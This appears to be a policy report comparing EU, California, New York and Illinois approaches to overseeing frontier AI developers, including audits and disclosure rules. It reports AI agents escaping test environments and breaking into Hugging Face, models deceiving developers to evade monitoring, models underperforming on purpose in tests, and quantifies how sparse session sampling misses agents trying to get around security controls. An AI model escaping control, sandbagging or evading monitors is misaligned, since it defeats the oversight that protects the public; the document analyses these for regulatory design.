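During its year without enforcement powers, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed risk management with developers and asked them to improve it. The European Commission still describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, recalls the approach as very cooperative.

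The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. In October, when officials were still reviewing the replies, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that some recipients were Chinese. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

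The summer's break-ins by AI agents are the harder cases. In mid-October Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had already judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek reports that both companies had replied by 24 November.

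In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

Five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the regulator was still gathering facts. The US Commerce Department's export directive in June took effect much faster, but it gave Anthropic no comparable procedure. The EU's steps protect developers from hasty or political decisions, but they would be a serious drawback if a dangerous model stayed in use while officials exchanged letters with its developer.

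### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

Whether the Act applies to OpenAI's case may depend on the definition of a general-purpose AI model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are put on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies because the model behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased.

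According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. This reading is strained, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and a model's breaking into another company's computers does not put it on the market.

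Article 55 offers better support. It covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and signatories of the Code have promised to manage risk before and after release. Bloomberg's sources similarly describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could still argue that Article 55 applies only to models within the Act's definition, and that a promise in a voluntary code cannot extend the law. OpenAI's breach also took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

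According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's duties cover a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps its developer's researchers might meet neither condition. If the courts read the duties this narrowly, the Act will leave much the same gap as a review at launch.

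### Loose standards and company documents

The Code is far more specific than the Act, but much of it depends on the word "appropriate". Under its glossary, an appropriate measure may follow "best practice", defined as what the developers of these models accept as best. If all the leading companies used the same poor tests, those tests could count as best practice. The AI Office can reject a weak justification, but no public standard sets how much risk is acceptable. According to Arab48, Virkkunen's answer is that the office will guide companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take, drawing on recommendations from the scientific panel.

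The AI Office also relies heavily on developers' own reports. Developers may submit the Model Report on the day of release, which leaves the Office no time to read it before the public starts using the model. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer sends an interim version without delay. The Code also allows redactions that national security laws require, so an American developer might have to withhold classified test results from the Office, even though these could be the most alarming ones.

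Random samples and outside evaluators make a misleading report harder to write. The Code also lets evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access they received. But a developer that left out a category of danger could still submit a report that looked complete, and officials would need the skill and time to notice the omission.

### Staff and political pressure

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff in five units, only one of which dealt with AI safety. The others did work such as supporting research and promoting the use of AI. The Commission says it has now established "the structures and competencies" for enforcement, but its statement includes no staff numbers. The office's workload has also grown. According to Mondaq, it now also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models, and AI within the largest online platforms and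 search engines.

The office has help from a lead scientific adviser and from the scientific panel, whose 60 members include Bengio. The panel can point to dangers and recommend questions, but it cannot replace permanent staff who read every report and follow up on the answers. A case against two of the world's best-funded AI companies could occupy many of those staff.

Politicians have meanwhile softened other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed practical problems it had to solve for the Act to work. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, which is some evidence against the charge that the EU is retreating on frontier AI.

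Pressure from Washington may matter more, because most of the leading developers are American. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission decides whether to open such proceedings, and it also conducts the EU's trade negotiations with the United States. A regulator separate from those negotiations would find it easier to ignore the threat of tariffs.

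Virkkunen says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. According to AWP, she has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But under the Act, the company first decides whether to release the system, and the Commission would have to act after the launch if it disagreed.

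## The case for mandatory disclosure first

California and New York demand less of developers than the European Union does. Their laws require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but not to keep the risk from its model below an acceptable level. Supporters regard these duties as a first step.

### Evidence before rules

Advocates of requiring disclosure first start from the difficulty of undoing a bad rule. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the history of the internet that early choices about a technology can shape it for a long time. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to regulate home taping. The personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on heavy regulation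 of AI and spend the time hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers, all of which takes years.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench a policy that does not work, while one that delays may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check.

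Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. A state could therefore tighten its rules before anyone was hurt, in response to a worrying test result that a company had to publish.

The two reports share several contributors, including their lead writer, Scott Singer. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and worked on the second, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor to the second now works at the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

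Singer and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into other organisations' databases, are now documented. They still call California's SB 53 a critical first step, but think the state needs better outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI systems that automate AI research.

### What the two laws require

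California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many passages in the two laws are nearly identical (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, 2026). In March 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

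These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. The subjects include the abilities that would make a model a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around its developer's oversight. The laws set the subjects but leave the content to the company. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

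When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

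Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

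| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
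| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on safety risks | None in the act |
| Registration | None | At least every two years |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, neither law would require the developer to report the theft. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgment the developer makes first.

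Employees are California's main safeguard against a developer that stays silent. If staff who assess or manage these risks have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public, it cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it.

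Late bargaining weakened both laws. California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final amendments. The last change could leave hired testers unprotected, though they may be among the first to see a danger. New York's original bill had penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both states also dropped clauses on outside audits.

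### New York's registry and testing centre

New York is setting up more administration around its law than California has. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people. The requirement resembles a licence, except that nothing in the act lets the office reject a statement because a model is unsafe.

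The Paypers (2026) reports that the state has opened an online portal where developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the system. On 21 September Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at a technology company, who became deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, staff of the financial regulator who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time employees were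 to follow. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua puts the budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million.

In November Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. Its researchers will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. They will use Empire AI, the state's computing programme, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

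The centre could give New York something close to an adequacy review, which California's law lacks. But the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give the centre access to unreleased models. DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The act gives it no express power to decide how strict a framework must be.

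### Broken promises and weak ones

Both laws penalize the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

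Suppose Developer A promises in its framework that outside testers will spend three weeks trying to use each new model for cyberattacks before release. A rival announces a launch, so A stops the tests after one week, releases its model and states in the transparency report that it followed its framework. A has broken its framework and made a false statement about it. If A had published no transparency report, it would have violated the requirement to publish one instead. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, and would need little more than the framework, the report and the testers' records to prove the case.

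Developer B's framework instead treats a model's cyber abilities as dangerous only if the model can shut down a national power grid without human help. It promises that senior managers will "consider appropriate safeguards" if a model reaches that threshold. B's staff find that a new model can break into hospital networks by itself. They correctly record that the model is below the threshold, publish a summary of the results and release the model with no extra protection. B has kept its promises and told the truth, so it has not violated SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The researchers in Binghamton might conclude that the framework is far too weak, but that finding carries no penalty under either law.

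B's model could easily be the more dangerous of the two, yet only A would face a fine.

### California's first year

California's legislators stated in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all gave consistent or sufficient information. For those companies, the main change in 2026 was that breaking their own frameworks became punishable.

Outsiders can see only part of how California's disclosure rules have worked. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. Unless a company announces an incident itself, the public cannot tell whether it filed a report.

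The best-known complaint of a breach came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent actions such as sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

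SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the sentence in OpenAI's framework meant. Even if OpenAI clearly lost, other companies would learn to word their frameworks more loosely.

California's biggest action so far concerns the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California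 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The reported claims rest on California's general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under SB 53, he could seek only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The break-in is also a poor fit for SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since it caused no reported injuries and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion.

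California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. It also says every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

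If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the "verify" half of "trust but verify" is not yet working. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not give it power to test a model or demand unredacted documents. More than ten months after the law took effect, the attorney general had to go to court, complaining that OpenAI's lack of transparency hid the extent of its violations. Publication has still helped him, because part of his case is that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, and the more a company must publish, the more statements a court can compare with its conduct.

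### Whether companies will write strict frameworks

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and colleagues agree. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports this view. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report on the model, and OpenAI had to answer in public.

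Rules that companies write for themselves constrain only the companies that write strict ones. Lawyers for a developer with strict rules would advise it to copy a developer with looser ones. SB 53 also appears to let a company loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to 30 days later.

Supporters can answer that everyone will see which company has the weakest framework, and that customers, journalists and legislators will react. That might deter a company that sells to banks and hospitals from adopting a weak framework, because those buyers ask about security. It would do less to deter a developer whose customers care mainly about price. Vague frameworks are also hard to compare with precise ones. A minimum standard would solve this more directly, but the state would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that disclosure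 was supposed to let it postpone.

A disclosure law needs a way to move to stricter rules when evidence shows they are needed. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered, and starting in 2028, DIGIT can suggest changes to the RAISE Act in its yearly reports. Neither law specifies how serious a finding must be to require action.

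Politicians have not waited for the reports. In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. That month Hochul said New York was considering mandatory kill switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and California's first summary of incidents was months away.

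## The case for mandatory independent audits

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, it had only public documents as evidence. It had no right to see OpenAI's test logs or the records of the decision to release GPT-5.3-Codex, and neither California's law nor New York's would give it that right. Supporters of mandatory audits want the law to require an independent auditor who can read those records and must keep them confidential.

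### Evidence that companies cannot publish

Developers often have good reasons for secrecy, as Brundage and colleagues accept. A company that explained exactly how its filters detect requests for help with a pathogen would teach attackers to avoid them, and developers already withhold some details of how they think people might use a model to build weapons. Readers of a published safety report therefore cannot tell how hard the testers tried, or whether the company softened an awkward result. An auditor bound by confidentiality can study the full evidence and publish only a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books.

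Secrecy will probably matter more as models improve. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. Outsiders who test only the public product would learn little about either. A capable model might also underperform on purpose in a test, and testers are more likely to notice this if they can examine its internal workings.

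Governments could do this checking, and UK AISI and CAISI already do some of it. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, both to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI and because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about forcing companies to accept audits. Customers and insurers may demand audits anyway, but some developers barely depend on customers. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, does not prioritise releasing products. And if only careful companies pay for audits, their careless rivals avoid the cost. Brundage and colleagues see a legal mandate as a hedge against these market failures, but warn that a clumsy one could burden developers without making anyone safer. They recommend more firmly that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and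 defence. Some contributors work at organisations that test or certify technology, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain if a law created demand for audits.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor gets more access, takes more time and relies less on the company's own claims.

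| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration | A conclusion the auditor could reach | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Now |
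| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Months at least | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; any system, decision or relevant internal message | Several years | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
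| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves and inspections at short notice | Continuous | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says. Standard tests may reveal a dangerous ability, and the auditor may spot an obvious gap between the company's policy and its documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits of this kind. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

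An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand, and can catch careless work or a company that reports only its flattering results. Because the auditor examines only samples, a company could probably still hide a whole model. At AAL-3, auditors would track how the company uses its chips, because unexplained computing time may point to a secret training run. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

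Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their 2027 dates depend on large investments beginning soon. A legislature that required audits today could therefore expect them to expose negligence but could not rely on them to expose fraud.

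Rough estimates put the cost of auditing at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has released a new model and hires an auditor for a four-month audit at AAL-2. In its safety framework, the developer promises, among other things, that staff will review a random 1 percent of the sessions in which AI agents work on the company's own systems.

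The developer and auditor first sign a contract that sets which models, risks and departments the auditor will examine. The developer probably has the most influence at this stage. It could offer its best-protected public model and leave out a research model that has wider access to company systems. The auditor's conclusion could then mislead readers about the company even if it was accurate for the public model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole and to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also recommend that the auditor write down the tests, and what would count as failure, before seeing any results.

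The developer and auditor then agree on terms of access. The developer may lend the auditor monitored laptops or let the team read sensitive files only on its premises. It can slow the audit by answering requests late, or withhold a file, citing security. Financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client keeps evidence from them, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without good reason.

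The auditor then reads the company's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, along with the release checklist, the decision records and reports of earlier incidents. The company wrote all of these, so the auditor compares a sample with the original logs. For the 1 percent promise, the auditor would check whether the company chose the sessions at random and whether anyone read them.

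Interviews show how people apply the rules in practice. An engineer might explain that managers approved the release before a test had finished, which the paperwork would not reveal. Staff may be less open if they expect their managers to find out what they said, so their fear can affect the audit's result even if the developer doesn't interfere directly.

Next the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and runs others, including attacks on the model with its safeguards switched off. A developer could supply a better-behaved version than the one its customers use, so the auditor compares statistical patterns in both versions' outputs. The developer could also train the model on the auditor's questions and raise its score next time. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant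 distinctive data among the questions so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on them.

The developer sees the draft findings and can correct factual mistakes or supply missing evidence. The auditor records the developer's objections, and an arbitrator may settle disputes. The developer can also fix a problem before publication, which is one of the main benefits of an audit. But if the final report mentions only the repaired safeguard, readers will not learn how long the model ran without a working one.

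After an audit, the company's board and senior executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a summary, which the company may write if the auditor confirms that it is fair. Companies have had much more control over the assessments they have allowed so far. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used confidential information, and that some did not name the assessors.

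### Following the plan and having a good one

Suppose the auditor finds that the developer's agents ran 100,000 sessions a week and that staff reviewed a properly random sample of 1,000, as the developer had promised. The developer passes a compliance audit.

In an adequacy review, auditors would assess what those 1,000 reviews could catch. If agents tried to get around the company's security controls in 20 sessions that week, a random 1 percent sample would have only about an 18 percent chance of including any of them. To raise the chance to 95 percent, staff would have to review about 14 percent of sessions, or 14,000 a week. The company would probably need software to do most of that work.

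Whether 18 percent is too low depends on what the agents could do unnoticed. It might be enough for agents that only tidy up documents, but many reviewers would object if the agents had access to the training code of the next model. The compliance auditor can reach an answer by counting records, while the adequacy reviewer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two competent reviewers could disagree about that.

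Legislators find a compliance audit easier to write into law because they can use the company's own framework as the standard instead of setting one. But a company can avoid failing by making its promises vaguer, as it can under the disclosure laws. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors measure companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies.

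### Why California and New York removed their audit clauses

The audit clause in California's SB 53 lasted less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, proposed annual audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

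Legislators had dropped the clause by early September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and other associations demanded changes. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports complaints about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

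The trade-secret objection is a better argument against publication than against audits, since an auditor can study a secret without publishing it. Paperwork was a real burden, but the audit clause would not have required any for more than four years. Transformer concluded that the bill now relied on "trust" more than "verify", because the state would learn of most broken promises only if an insider reported them. Contractors would have been among the best placed to do that, but the same amendments removed their whistleblower protection.

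Before passing the RAISE Act, New York's legislators removed a clause that would have required a third party to review a developer's safety plan. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* attributes the removal to concerns about cost and effectiveness. The act was later rewritten to resemble California's approach, but the clause was not restored.

Cost is a weak objection to mandatory audits of the largest companies. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of that revenue on it, plus staff time. Doubts about whether audits work were more reasonable in 2025, when the best available assessments reached only AAL-1.

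### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires annual audits, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York because of this requirement. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise contrasts it with laws that rely on what developers report about themselves.

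Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use the same thresholds. The Illinois audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

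The audit covers the part of the act that requires a safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of the risks of internal use, and truthful statements about all of these. A developer must follow its framework, so the auditor has to check practice as well as paperwork. The audit does not have to cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different part of the act. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough, and the auditor may recommend improvements only to how the developer ensures compliance.

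The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The act does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve.

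The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. The act does not mention testing models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model, or that the audit standards require interviews, but a developer could dispute both claims. Auditors in Illinois could therefore have good access to documents but much weaker access to models than AAL-2 calls for.

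The finished report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of those involved, and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The act allows redactions even when officials ask for access. It also exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to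 obtain them sometimes, perhaps through a court.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Skipping a first audit could therefore cost less than a thorough one, although the company would also have to explain the missing report to its customers. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. Public supervision of auditors is also at an early stage elsewhere, though California and Virginia took steps toward it in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.

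The act may also affect any federal AI law. Illinois lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

### Auditors cannot stop a release

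An auditor who finds that a model can evade its safeguards can put that in a report but cannot block the model. Under the Illinois act, the report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish it. The act does not require the auditor to warn the state in the meantime, and the developer's confidentiality terms might forbid it. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees who handle these risks but probably do not extend to an outside auditor's staff.

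Brundage and colleagues reply that audits are only one part of oversight. They want public authorities to set minimum standards and punish companies that break them, and buyers and insurers to use audit findings when choosing or pricing products. They also expect developers to fix weaknesses earlier if they know an outside audit is coming. In Illinois, a company that breaks its own framework commits a punishable violation, so an auditor's report of a breach would give the attorney general, from the start, the kind of evidence that California's Rob Bonta has had to seek by subpoena.

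This works only for violations. If the auditor finds that a model is dangerous but that the developer has followed its framework, the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under the act.

### Reports that go out of date

An annual audit is poorly suited to models that change every few weeks. If an auditor finished work in March and the developer connected the model to customers' email in April, the March report would have little bearing on whether an attacker could use the model to steal messages. The Illinois act does not require a new audit after a release, a major change or an incident.

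Besides extra checks after major releases and incidents, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version and filter settings, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Software would watch for smaller changes between reviews. Auditors could also work permanently inside the company, as US inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

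This is a sensible answer, but much of it does not exist yet. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an auditor has to look again. Gottheimer's bill has the same problem with the word "substantial". Going out of date is also a less serious problem for a compliance audit than for tests of a model. A finding that managers ignored their own release procedure in March is still useful to a regulator in October.

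### What a clean report is worth

The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have a strong incentive to be honest because a single fraud can destroy them. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. But investors had relied on Andersen's approval, and its collapse did not return their money. The harm from a catastrophe involving an AI model could be even harder to repair.

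Even honest audits can mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean opinion rules out fraud while auditors claim much less. A customer who reads that a model is "independently audited" may similarly assume that the auditor found it safe, when the auditor may have confirmed only that the developer reviewed 1 percent of its agents' sessions, as promised.

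The assurance levels partly address this problem. An insurer reading a report marked AAL-1 would know that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust. That would help professional readers if auditors applied the levels consistently, but most customers would never check them. The Illinois act does not require auditors to state a level, although an expert could estimate one from the description of methods and evidence.

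Giving auditors more access does not make up for a weak standard. Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to meet them, and that existing regulations contain few such standards. They do not choose a remedy, but mention proposals under which a government would set the level of risk that developers must stay below and private bodies would work out how to achieve it. Illinois has set no such level, so a developer there could pass every annual audit even if most of its agents' attempts to evade its controls went unnoticed.

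## The case for licensed private verifiers

In Illinois, a developer writes the standard for its own audit and can hire any qualified auditor that has no financial tie to it. Supporters of licensed verifiers want to restrict both choices. A public body would define the result that developers must achieve and issue revocable licences to the private firms that check in detail whether developers have achieved it.

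### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the theory behind this position. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first proposed the idea for AI in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model.

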